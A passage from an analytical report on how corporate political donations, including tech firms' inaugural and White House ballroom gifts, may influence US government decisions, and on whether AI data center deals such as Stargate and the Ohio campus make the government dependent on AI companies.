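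Mazza told the newspaper that nobody knows whether such returns are normal. He and his coauthors studied a campaign that succeeded, and an average return would have to include campaigns that failed. Companies could also use the tax break without having lobbied for it, so Eli Lilly might have saved the same $2 billion by leaving the lobbying to others. In *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014) called the earlier evidence of high returns largely descriptive and tried to isolate the effect of lobbying itself. They estimated that an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings for the median company, which is still a very high return but about a seventh of the earlier figure.

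*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines exemptions from the tariffs that Trump imposed on Chinese goods in 2018. Companies could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. The office decided each application itself, with little outside oversight, whereas a tax break needs a majority in both houses of Congress.

Fotak and colleagues examined 7,015 applications for tariff exemptions from publicly traded companies, of which the office approved 14.6 percent. They counted only political money from the 2016 election cycle, before anyone knew about the tariffs, so companies could not have given it to win exemptions. A company whose PAC had given one standard deviation more to Republicans (a measure of how much companies typically differ) was 3.9 percentage points more likely to get its exemption, while one whose PAC had given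 one standard deviation more to Democrats was 3.4 points less likely. Companies that lobbied more were also approved more often, but that result was not statistically significant in several of their checks.

The penalty for giving to Democrats is the most revealing result. Donors sometimes do better because they get to explain their case, but having given to the other party does not make a company explain its case any worse. Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials were rewarding friends and punishing opponents. The pattern remained when they excluded companies from solidly Republican states, and when they accounted for exposure to political risk in case the most vulnerable companies had given most.

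Even here, money mattered much less than the official criteria. The office almost never exempted products from industries that China had declared strategic. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending it would have approved about 930 applications instead of 1,024. They also found that political contributions made no difference to exemptions from the steel and aluminum tariffs, which the Commerce Department handled under an inspector general's oversight.

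In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers acknowledge that they studied only one administration. That is a serious limit on a general theory of political money, but it matters less here because the same president is back in office.

### Companies close to the second Trump administration

Investors expected Republican-aligned companies to do well under Trump. Koch and Schiereck found in *How CEO donations drive stock prices* that within days of the 2024 election, shares in companies whose chief executives leaned Republican in their donations had gained 3.5 percentage points more than shares in those whose chief executives leaned Democratic. In *The Value of Corporate Political Alignment*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) followed 71 companies during the campaign. For each percentage point Trump gained in the betting markets, shares in Republican-affiliated companies gained 0.25 percent relative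 to shares in Democratic-affiliated companies.

Neither result shows that donations caused the gains. Executives in industries that expect lower taxes or lighter regulation from Republicans have reason to support them, and their companies' shares would rise on a Republican victory even if the executives had donated nothing. Taken literally, Aktuğ and Torul's figure would mean a 25 percent gap between certain defeat and certain victory, and it is hard to believe that political ties alone would produce a gap that large.

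There is less research on what the administration has done since then. Public Citizen (2026) found that agencies had dropped or frozen federal enforcement cases against 55 companies with ties to the administration, 31 of which had given to the inauguration or the White House ballroom. Baab reported for Quartz that the full list had 166 companies, so about a fifth were donors of this kind. To test whether the gifts helped, a researcher would also need the share of donors among companies whose cases went ahead. A similar share there would suggest that the gifts made no difference. Talking Points Memo's *Politically Connected Firms Benefit From Trump Tariff Exemptions Amid Secrecy, Confusion* describes well-connected companies that benefited from exemptions to the 2025 tariffs, but the secrecy it describes also makes a study like Fotak's difficult.

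Economists do not appear to have studied inaugural gifts with the methods they use for campaign donations. The closest work is a count by the watchdog group OpenSecrets, reported in Salon's *What can inauguration donors expect in return* (2025), of federal contractors that gave in 2017 and won contracts that year. It has the same weakness as Public Citizen's tally, because most of those companies had also won contracts the year before. A proper test would be hard to design because donors don't give at random, and by 2025 so many large technology companies had given that few were left for comparison.

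### Which AI decisions money could sway

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A donation can easily get someone a meeting without changing a vote, and a favor worth millions can be too small to show up in the share price of a huge company. It also seems to matter who makes the decision and how much discretion they have. Members of Congress have to vote in public and face their constituents, while the trade office could turn down an application without much explanation.

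Political contributions do not always influence executive decisions, though. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite a study of the International Trade Administration, a Commerce Department agency that rules on unfair imports, which found that an industry's PAC contributions typically did not improve its chances of a favorable ruling. The steel and aluminum exemptions are another example. Money seems most likely to influence decisions when officials have wide discretion and nobody outside checks their reasons.

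A vote on a federal frontier AI law would be more like the votes that Ansolabehere and colleagues studied. The law would attract heavy press coverage and organized opponents, and members would have to defend their votes at home. Its details may be easier to influence. A revenue threshold or a definition of "developer" can determine which companies the law covers, but few voters will read such provisions.

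Many of the decisions that matter most to AI companies do not need a vote in Congress. The government decides which chips Nvidia may sell in China and which companies the Pentagon treats as security risks. In June 2026 it also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. These decisions can single out one company, and officials can justify them on national security grounds, which makes judges reluctant to interfere. They resemble the China tariff exemptions much more than they resemble congressional votes, so the evidence that money buys little is least reassuring about them.

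Decisions about AI companies get more public attention than the tariff exemptions did. Almost nobody noticed when a Tennessee grill maker that had spent $40,000 on lobbying won several exemptions, whereas a decision about Nvidia's chips is front-page news. AI companies also have powerful opponents, often each other. Under an older system in which Congress suspended individual tariffs, a company was less likely to get its way when other companies objected, according to research cited by Fotak and colleagues. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chip exports, and Google and Meta disagreed about a standards body, so a gift from one side may only offset a gift from the other.

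Even a weak effect would be enough to explain the giving. An inaugural gift a tenth as effective as Republican donations were in the tariff study would raise a company's odds by about 0.4 percentage points. That is roughly eight times the increase Amazon would need to come out ahead in the $2.2 billion example, but far too small for an outsider to detect in any single decision.

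## What donors to the 2025 inauguration gave and what followed

More than 650 donors paid for Donald Trump's second inauguration, and nearly 140 of them gave at least $1 million, according to Yahoo Finance's *Chicken, crypto and Nvidia*. The inaugural committee's first filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) showed $239 million after refunds, a total the Trump Vance Inaugural Committee (2025) later corrected to $240.6 million. Higher figures, such as the $247.7 million on the FEC's *Trump Vance Inaugural Committee, Inc* page, count gifts before refunds. The previous record was the $107 million raised for Trump's 2017 inauguration, twice the $53.2 million Barack Obama raised in 2009, according to Fortune's *Here’s Who Donated to President Trump’s Gigantic Inauguration Fund* (2017).

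Pilgrim's Pride, a poultry producer, made the largest gift, $5 million, followed by the cryptocurrency company Ripple, which gave nearly $4.9 million. More than 120 donors gave exactly $1 million, including most of the big technology donors.

| Donor | 2017 (Trump) | 2021 (Biden) | 2025 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $58,000 | $276,000 | $1 million, plus video streaming worth about $1 million |
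| Google | $285,000 | $285,000 | $1 million |
| Meta | Nothing | Nothing | $1 million |
| Microsoft | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Charter Communications (cable) | $250,000 | $350,000 | $1 million |
| Nvidia | – | – | $1 million |
| X | – | – | $1 million |
| Tim Cook of Apple, personally | – | – | $1 million |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, personally | – | – | $1 million |

Most of the earlier figures come from *Amazon will contribute $1 million to Trump's inauguration* (2024), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The story did not cover earlier giving by the donors marked with a dash. Michigan Public (2024) reported Amazon's gift to Biden, and Public Citizen reported Charter's gifts in *Corporations and Billionaires Funnel Millions Into Trump Inauguration Committee*. The Western Journal, citing The Hill, puts Google's 2021 gift at $337,000.

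Cash gifts are the fairer comparison because Amazon, whose increase looks the most striking, had also streamed Biden's inauguration. Charter, which does not build AI models, nearly tripled its gift too. The inaugural committee had offered its best package of events to million-dollar donors. The companies seem to have been paying a going rate, since companies that wanted different favors would probably have paid different amounts if each had worked out what its favor was worth.

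### Gifts that the committee left out

In July 2025, NOTUS reported gaps between companies' reports to Congress and the inaugural committee's filing. The committee then corrected its figures for Amazon, Microsoft and General Motors, according to NOTUS's *Democratic Lawmakers Demand Answers on Trump Inaugural Fundraising ‘Discrepancies’*. It had left out nearly $900,000 from Amazon, $250,000 from Microsoft and $538,000 worth of vehicles from General Motors.

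In *Discrepancies in campaign finance filings for President Trump's inauguration should concern lawmakers*, published in The Reform Compass, Issue One counted at least ten errors in the inaugural committee's filings. The first filing left out nearly $3 million in donations, including $1 million from X. It also credited $1 million from Alexander Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, to an accounting firm. The committee had filed seven amended reports by late September 2025 but still had not reported a $150,000 gift from a health insurer.

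These errors came to about 1 percent of the money, and Obama's and Biden's committees also amended their reports. Amazon did not hide its gift, which it had announced in December 2024 and reported to Congress. Journalists and watchdog groups caught several of the errors by comparing the committee's filing with reports that only lobbyists and their employers have to file. A bigger concern is that this method cannot catch a missing gift from a wealthy individual who does not lobby.

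Seventeen Democrats in Congress asked the committee why its corrections had taken months. Its spokeswoman, Danielle Alvarez, did not explain the delay to NOTUS but said that Democrats "should not be hostile towards the president's incredible success".

### Who sat behind the president

Five days before the ceremony, Fortune's *Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk will attend Trump inauguration* (2025) reported a plan for the three men to sit together on the outdoor platform with other prominent guests, including cabinet nominees. Freezing weather then forced the ceremony into the Capitol Rotunda, which holds about 600 people, according to WSB-TV's *What to know about the tech execs who were front and center* (2025). The Guardian's *Trump inauguration* reported that the move disrupted the seating and put the executives ahead of the nominees.

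Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg, Cook, Sundar Pichai of Google and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok sat directly behind Trump's family, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech favored with better seats than Cabinet nominees at Trump inauguration* (2025). Several Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, had to watch from an overflow room, Poynter noted. Seats that close to a president usually go to family, former presidents and other honored guests, according to Newsday (2025). The weather partly explains the seating, but the organizers had already planned to give at least three of the executives places of honor.

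Major donors were supposed to get access to six events, including the swearing-in and a candlelight dinner with the Trumps, but there were not enough places. *Trump's inauguration is reportedly sold out of VIP tickets* (Smith, 2025) reported on January 9 that some people who had given more than $1 million were on waiting lists. Nearly 140 donors gave at least as much as Meta did, but only a handful of executives sat behind the family, so money alone did not get them those seats. The organizers presumably chose them for their fame, their companies' importance or their relationship with Trump.

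Attendance could still be valuable as a signal. An agency lawyer deciding whether to pursue a case against Meta would have seen Zuckerberg behind the president and might reasonably wonder whether the White House would welcome the case, even if no one there said anything. Such influence is hard to detect because a lawyer who quietly decides against a case leaves little evidence.

Companies also watch each other. Meta and Amazon both confirmed their gifts on December 12, 2024. Google, Microsoft and Adobe all confirmed theirs on January 9, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, Google, Adobe Give $1 Million Each to Inaugural* (2025). Smith reported the same day that the events were full, so tickets were probably not the main reason to give. Once most of an industry has given, a company that has not may worry that not giving will look like opposition.

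Publicizing a donation also showed investors that a company was on good terms with the new government. Deccan Herald reported that many donors had announced their gifts partly to show they were backing Trump. But a seat at the inauguration did not guarantee good treatment. When the donor list came out in April, tariffs were hurting many of the donors, and Nvidia was facing a loss of about $5.5 billion from the trade dispute with China, according to Business Standard.

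### The White House ballroom

Several of the same companies later gave much more to Trump's ballroom. In October 2025, as crews demolished the East Wing to make room for it, the White House named 37 donors, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but did not say how much each had given (Paoli, *Meet all 37 White House ballroom donors funding the $300 million build*, 2025). Three Democratic senators complained that they could tie only $60 million of the roughly $200 million collected by then to specific donors (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, *Senate Democrats Probe “Pay-to-Play Corruption” Behind Trump’s Privately Funded White House Ballroom*, 2025).

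The companies disclosed a little more when members of Congress wrote to them. Microsoft said a fundraiser had contacted it about a possible donation, and Amazon said that from August 2025 it had discussed "potential giving amounts" and a donor dinner with the ballroom project's fundraisers (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Min Release New Details on Trump Ballroom Donations by Giant Corporations*, 2026). Meta and Nvidia did not answer a question about whether they had been promised anything, though a cautious lawyer might advise any company not to answer.

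The comparison that caught errors in the inaugural filings did not work for gifts to the White House ballroom. The Independent's *Trump’s push to have donors fund his $400 million White House ballroom* reported that the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington found at least 22 companies had left their ballroom gifts out of their lobbying reports. In August 2026 Trump promised to release a list of donors, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Trump pledges to release private donor list for White House ballroom project* (2026).

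In October 2026, The Washington Post reported on a leaked internal spreadsheet of 67 donations to Trump's ballroom. They were worth $333 million, of which $77 million came from donors who had asked to remain anonymous. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post says*, noted that Nvidia had been missing from the White House's list a year earlier. Trump had said that he and his friends were paying for the whole project, but he was not on the spreadsheet.

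Nvidia had asked for anonymity for its gift to the White House ballroom project, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump White House ballroom donor list revealed*. Its spokesman told the Post that the company had spoken publicly about the gift ever since making it, Mint's *Nvidia, Apple among donors to Trump's $400 million White House ballroom project* reported. Nvidia did acknowledge the gift when Congress asked, but the request for anonymity is revealing because a hidden gift cannot impress investors or rivals, while the president could still know about it. Nvidia's representatives were on the guest list for his thank-you dinner, according to a copy obtained by CBS News for *What donors to Trump's White House ballroom stand to gain*.

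The size of the gifts also makes them harder to dismiss as routine. Cook gave $1 million to the inauguration, and Apple gave 25 times as much to the White House ballroom. AT&T and Microsoft could point to past donations to inaugurations under both parties, but no company had a similar history of funding White House ballrooms. Google's $22 million differs from the other gifts because it came from the settlement of Trump's lawsuit against YouTube.

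The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said technology companies had paid for the ballroom "fully expecting a return on their investment", according to Common Dreams' *'Blatant Corruption'*. The Post said its reporting did not show that any donation had led to a favor. In several of its examples, the favorable decision came before the gift. The Federal Communications Commission dropped an investigation of Charles Ergen's company EchoStar in September 2025, and Ergen gave the first half of his $25 million in December. One month after announcing an agreement with the government's purchasing agency, the software company ServiceNow committed $5 million.

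A donor who gives after a decision might be thanking the president or hoping for the next favor. Nvidia became a donor in October 2025, about two months after it agreed to share its revenue from H20 chip sales to China and two months before Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200. A company that repeatedly needs the government's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if neither side links a gift to a decision.

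### Donors' contracts and enforcement cases

In *Ballroom Billions*, Golinger, O'Grady and Claypool of Public Citizen examined 27 corporate donors, 21 named by the White House and six by news outlets. They found that 14 had received new or larger federal contracts worth more than $50 billion in the previous six months. Over five and a half years, 19 of the 27 had received contracts worth $338 billion. They also found that 16 were facing federal enforcement or had been facing it until the Trump administration suspended it.

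Lockheed Martin, the world's largest military contractor, accounted for $43.8 billion of the $50 billion contract total. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together received about $591 million, or just over 1 percent.

| Company | Ballroom gift | New or larger contracts in six months | Cases dropped or closed | Major cases still listed in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $25 million | None listed | None listed | Justice Department suit over smartphones |
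| Nvidia | $25 million | None listed | None listed | Justice Department antitrust investigation |
| Google | $22 million | $16.4 million | None listed | Justice Department investigation of a deal with Character.AI's founders |
| Microsoft | $10 million | $318.7 million | Challenge to its purchase of the game maker Activision | Two Federal Trade Commission (FTC) antitrust matters, both involving AI |
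| Amazon | $5 million | $255.7 million | None listed | FTC monopoly suit |
| Meta | $5 million | None listed | Investigation of its use of financial data | FTC monopoly suit |

Jon Golinger acknowledged to Fortune that Lockheed would probably have won large contracts without giving anything. He said this was the problem with a president asking such companies for money, because "The public can't trust one way or the other" (Gioino, 2026, *Lockheed, Palantir, and Amazon helped fund Trump's White House ballroom*). This is a good argument against asking contractors for gifts, but it is not evidence that the gifts affected any contract.

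Comparing each company with its own past is slightly more informative. By Golinger and colleagues' figures, Microsoft's new contracts were about a third larger than its six-month average since late 2020, and Amazon's were about three times as large as its average. These increases are consistent with gifts having helped, but also with the government buying more cloud computing and AI from everyone. A single big award can also distort a six-month figure.

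Apple and Nvidia gave the most of the six companies, yet Apple had received less than $2 million in federal contracts since late 2020 and Nvidia about $10 million. If they wanted something in return, it was more likely tariff relief, permission to export chips or gentler antitrust enforcement, none of which would appear in a count of contracts.

The figure of 16 donors with enforcement cases is hard to interpret because it combines companies whose cases the government had dropped with companies it was still pursuing. A dropped case might suggest that a gift worked, while a continuing case suggests that it has not, at least so far.

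### Whether donors fared better

Critics can point to many donors who did well. Sludge (2025) described a searchable website that listed the benefits inaugural donors had received, including dozens of halted enforcement actions. Meta benefited when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau closed its investigation of the company. But the administration was winding down most of the bureau's work at the time, so the bureau might also have dropped an investigation of a company that had given nothing.

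The large antitrust cases suggest that donors did not buy general protection. The first Trump administration filed monopoly suits against Google and Facebook in 2020, and the Biden administration filed them against Amazon in 2023 and Apple in 2024. All four companies or their leaders gave to the inauguration, and Trump's new appointees continued all four suits.

The Justice Department kept asking the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser until Judge Amit Mehta refused in September 2025. The FTC took Meta to trial in April 2025 and lost in November. Warren's office pointed out in January 2026 that Meta would benefit if the FTC chose not to appeal, but the FTC appealed that month. The agency also won a $2.5 billion settlement from Amazon in September 2025 over claims that the company had tricked customers into subscribing to Prime. Its monopoly suit against Amazon continued, as did the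 Justice Department's suit against Apple.

Many of Trump's appointees distrusted the platforms and accused them of censoring conservatives, so they may have continued these suits out of conviction. The companies could still have gained in less visible ways, such as by avoiding an investigation or settling on easier terms, but their $1 million donations did not end the famous lawsuits.

The FTC's inquiry into AI companies allows a small comparison between OpenAI, whose leaders made large gifts, and Anthropic, which was out of favor. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law and wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, though the agency said people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

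The Pentagon treated the two companies very differently, but Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's contract terms, which would explain the difference even if donations had no influence. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of donations from the effect of that refusal.

Because so few large technology companies did not donate, a convincing study would have to include other industries. Researchers could list every company with an open federal investigation or lawsuit on election day in 2024, before anyone had given to the inauguration. They would then match donors with non-donors of similar size and earlier support for Republicans that faced the same agency in a similar type and stage of case. If agencies later dropped a larger share of the donors' cases, that would be evidence that giving helped. The same comparison after Biden's inauguration would show whether the pattern was specific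 to Trump.

Such a study might detect only a large effect. Suppose agencies dropped cases against 24 of 60 donors (40 percent) and 90 of 300 other companies (30 percent). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

The waiting lists might allow a better test. If some million-dollar donors missed the dinners only because they paid late, they would resemble the donors who got in, except that they had less access. Comparing the two groups would show whether access mattered, separately from the gift. For the ballroom, the best comparison would be between companies that gave and companies that refused when fundraisers asked. That comparison would also test the view that companies pay under pressure, because if they do, the companies that refused should have fared worse afterward than before.

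Researchers would need the committee's guest lists and the fundraisers' records for this, and Congress may soon obtain some of them. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Senator Richard Blumenthal has asked Apple, Meta, Google, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and other ballroom donors for documents and threatened subpoenas once Democrats take control in January, according to The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records*.

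House Democrats have also told the Trust for the National Mall, which handles the donations, to preserve its records, IBTimes UK's *Trump's Sons and Jared Kushner Face Congressional Corruption Investigations* reported. They also sent requests to Meredith O'Rourke, Trump's chief fundraiser, who helped raise more than $800 million for his projects, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Open Probe Into Top Trump Fundraiser* (2026). O'Rourke's records may be the most useful if they show which companies declined to donate.

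### Bills to cap or disclose the gifts

Representative Mary Gay Scanlon, a Pennsylvania Democrat, reintroduced the Inaugural Fund Integrity Act in January 2025. It would cap gifts to an inaugural committee at $50,000, require rapid disclosure of donors and make the committee publish its spending. The Protecting Our Democracy Act, which the Campaign Legal Center supports, would also cap gifts and speed up disclosure. In November 2025 Warren and Representative Robert Garcia introduced the Stop Ballroom Bribery Act, which would restrict donations to the ballroom.

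None of these bills has become law, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats can reintroduce them, but Trump could veto any that pass. He has less reason to oppose a cap on inaugural gifts than a limit on his own building projects, since the next inauguration will be his successor's. Neither party knows who that will be, which may make 2027 a good time to agree on a cap.

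Under a $50,000 cap, the roughly 140 largest donors to the 2025 fund, who gave at least $140 million, could have given no more than $7 million. A president can hold a large inauguration under such a cap, although opponents could say that taxpayers would have to pay for the celebrations or the next president would have to do without some of them. Obama voluntarily limited gifts to $50,000 in 2009, refused corporate money and still raised $53.2 million, a record at the time.

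The White House makes a similar argument about the ballroom, saying critics would also complain if taxpayers were paying. The administration asked Congress for $1 billion for the project in 2026 and failed to get it. One reason to use public funding is that it requires a vote, which lets Congress decide whether the project is worth the money.

The White House's best argument against disclosure is privacy. After the leak, its spokesman Davis Ingle accused the Post of trying to "violate the privacy and free speech rights" of donors, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Suck-Up Ballroom Donors Are Finally Unmasked*. Someone who gives $10 to a controversial building has a fair claim to anonymity, but the claim is much weaker for a company that gives $25 million while waiting for an export license. A disclosure threshold of a few thousand dollars would protect the small donor without hiding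 the company. The ballroom's donors were hidden only from the public. Anonymity might reduce the danger of corruption if the president also could not find out who had given.

A cap would be easier to challenge in court than a disclosure rule. Donors could also move their money to something the law did not cover, as McChesney predicted they would. On December 4, 2026, two Democrats in Congress asked who had given $345 million to the National Park Service and whether the money was for other Trump projects, such as a planned triumphal arch, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Probe Whether $345 Million National Parks Donation Is Funding Trump's D.C* (2026). A law that covered only inaugurations and the ballroom would not cover that money.

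## Whether AI infrastructure deals make the government depend on the companies

A company has influence when officials want it to keep investing. Political scientists call this structural power, and a cap on gifts would not reduce it. Structural power may help explain why technology companies give so little compared with what is at stake, since a company that officials cannot do without may get what it wants without giving anything. It also matters for frontier AI, because a government that relies on building data centers quickly has a reason to avoid rules that might slow construction.

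### Lindblom's theory of structural power

The best-known account of why governments depend on business is *Politics and Markets* (1977), by the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom. In a market economy, executives decide where to build, how many people to hire and which technologies to develop. Voters blame politicians when those decisions leave them without work. Politicians can rarely order a company to invest, so they have to make investment attractive, which gives executives what Lindblom called a privileged position. Churches and environmental groups can lobby too, but the economy does not shrink when they lose. The New York Review of Books praised Lindblom for making this clear when many political scientists treated business as one interest group among many.

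In a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison", Lindblom argued that the punishment for displeasing business is automatic. If a state passes a strict pollution law, a manufacturer may decide that a new plant there would no longer be profitable. The jobs then go elsewhere and legislators become more cautious about the next law, even if the manufacturer was not trying to influence anyone.

Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates the theory with Tesla's car factory in the German state of Brandenburg. Tesla built most of the factory at its own risk, on preliminary permits, before the state gave final approval in March 2022. By then, refusing would have meant telling the company to tear the factory down.

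Governments have often passed laws that business disliked, so structural power has limits. The political scientist Thomas Paster, for example, asks how capitalist countries came to have welfare states, which raised employers' labor costs. David Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American business loses influence when the economy is strong and gains it when the economy is weak, because people then worry more about investment. If Vogel is right, the fall in AI shares in late 2026 should have made officials more protective of the industry, even though it made the companies poorer.

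### Stargate from the announcement to construction

On January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle. The joint venture would build AI data centers across the United States. Son promised $100 billion at first and $500 billion within five years, and Trump predicted more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately". SoftBank was to handle the finances and OpenAI the operations, with Son as chairman, according to Just Security. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi.

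The federal government put in no money. Trump hosted the announcement and promised to help the companies build and generate electricity, using emergency declarations if necessary. A week earlier, President Biden had signed an order offering Defense and Energy Department land for AI data centers, so federal support for building them did not begin with Trump or the donations to his inauguration.

Within hours, Elon Musk wrote on X that the partners "don't actually have the money", which Altman denied. Musk was largely right about the joint venture. More than a year later it had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers, according to The Information, as summarized in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had argued over who would do what. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centers, but lenders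 would not finance a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model, so it went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each.

Those separate deals did produce data centers. The first campus is in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe started construction in June 2024, before the White House event. Ellison mentioned at the announcement that work in Texas had begun. Oracle supplies OpenAI with computing power from Abilene, and the first part of the campus opened in 2025.

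In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle announced that they had agreed to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity at several American sites. One gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear reactor. They agreed to share the cost of delays and overruns. That October, work began on a 1-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas, which SoftBank's energy business will own and OpenAI will lease. OpenAI still missed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts through SoftBank and Oracle by the end of 2025, and bought computing power from Amazon, Google and others.

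This early history is weak evidence of dependence. Trump got publicity from the announcement whether or not anything was built, and the partners paid the government no penalty when their plans slipped. If officials had been counting on the $500 billion, they would have had good reason to ask for binding commitments, although companies with enough leverage might have refused.

### The Ohio campus

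The government has a much larger role in Stargate's biggest successor. In March 2026 the Energy and Commerce departments announced a partnership with SoftBank to build a 10-gigawatt data center campus around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. On August 17, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts of that capacity. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, will build, own and operate the data centers. According to OpenAI (2026), the first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028 and the rest by 2032, but only if the permits, power plants and financing are in place.

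The federal government owns only part of the site. The Department of Energy is leasing land at the former enrichment plant to an affiliate of SB Energy, which has promised to pay for a faster cleanup (Department of Energy, 2026). But Forster (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that the first data centers may not be on federal land, because SB Energy's permit applications cover a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby.

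Federal involvement in the power supply may matter more. Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, mainly to run the data centers. According to WHK Radio's *Japan to invest $36B in U.S. energy, mineral projects*, the money comes from the $550 billion that Japan agreed in 2025 to invest at the direction of the United States, in a deal that also set tariffs on Japanese imports at 15 percent. The US government will own the gas plant, according to both Switchgear Magazine's *Japan funds $33 B power campus in US* and *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

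Under terms signed in September 2025, the United States and Japan split the income from each project equally until Japan has recovered an agreed sum, after which the United States takes 90 percent. The Treasury would therefore earn more if OpenAI, or another tenant, kept buying electricity for decades. This makes the government dependent on the company in the way a landlord depends on a large tenant, though only partly, because SB Energy is also paying for $4.2 billion of transmission lines that could carry surplus power to other customers.

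Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, said in Cincinnati that the Ohio project involves no public dollars, according to WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*. That is fair if he meant federal spending, but the government also gave Japan lower tariffs as part of the same bargain, and tariffs are public revenue. Walsh also said the developer was paying for the power plants. Since Japan is financing them, that can be true only if the developer repays the money over time, for example through its electricity bills.

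The administration has also claimed credit for the campus, so it will be embarrassed if the tenant fails. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling the Japanese partnership "a direct result" of Trump's trade policies.

Most of the campus is still only planned. The gas plant now before Ohio's power siting board would generate 1.77 gigawatts, less than a fifth of the promised total, and the board will hold a public hearing on December 10, 2026, according to O'Connell in *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing*.

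### The dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's expansion. A backstop is a promise to cover some of the lenders' losses, which makes borrowing cheaper. Critics objected that taxpayers would carry the risk while OpenAI's shareholders kept the profits. Friar quickly withdrew the remark, and David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI. Altman said that the government should not guarantee OpenAI's data centers and that the market would deal with any bad bets the company made.

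However, OpenAI had recently sent the White House a letter urging the government to provide "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Altman said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. The distinction matters because a chip factory serves many customers. But the letter also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, which would have helped OpenAI much more directly.

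In Ohio, Nvidia has given a guarantee that provides part of what Friar had in mind. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) explains how it works. If OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying rent on a finished data center, SB Energy would look for another tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia would make up the difference between what SB Energy recovered and an agreed minimum. Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion in total for the first 4.25 gigawatts. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt. In return for the guarantee, Nvidia became the site's exclusive supplier, and it expects to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips there.

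Nvidia had first considered guaranteeing about $250 billion for the whole campus. Its shares fell 5 percent when the Journal reported this in July, and the companies reduced the guarantee before signing. Taxpayers could not have reacted so quickly to a federal guarantee, which is a good argument for leaving the risk with private investors.

A private guarantee may still leave the government exposed, because so many Americans own Nvidia shares through their retirement plans. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, a column opposing any rescue, Daniel Horowitz puts Nvidia's maximum exposure to guarantees at $118 billion. He also cites International Monetary Fund figures on 14 deals since 2023, which combined about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt with $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. In such deals, companies invest in their own customers,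 who borrow more money and spend it on the investors' products. If one large customer failed, it could therefore hurt its suppliers and lenders at the same time, and officials might feel they had to step in even though no contract required it.

OpenAI has also offered the government a share of the company. In 2026 it was discussing a 5 percent stake, then worth nearly $43 billion, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Altman wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and other developers to put the same share into a public fund, which would probably need an act of Congress. Trump said the public could become very rich. Blaze Media's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026) warned that once the government held a stake, officials would justify every subsidy and rescue as protecting the public's investment.

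The warning is reasonable but somewhat overstated. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the fund would lose about $4.3 billion. But the federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, which gives it a larger claim on a profitable AI company's future earnings than a 5 percent stake would. The stake would matter more politically than financially, especially if citizens received regular payments from it and blamed new regulation for any drop in them.

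### MGX, the Gulf and the Trump family's crypto business

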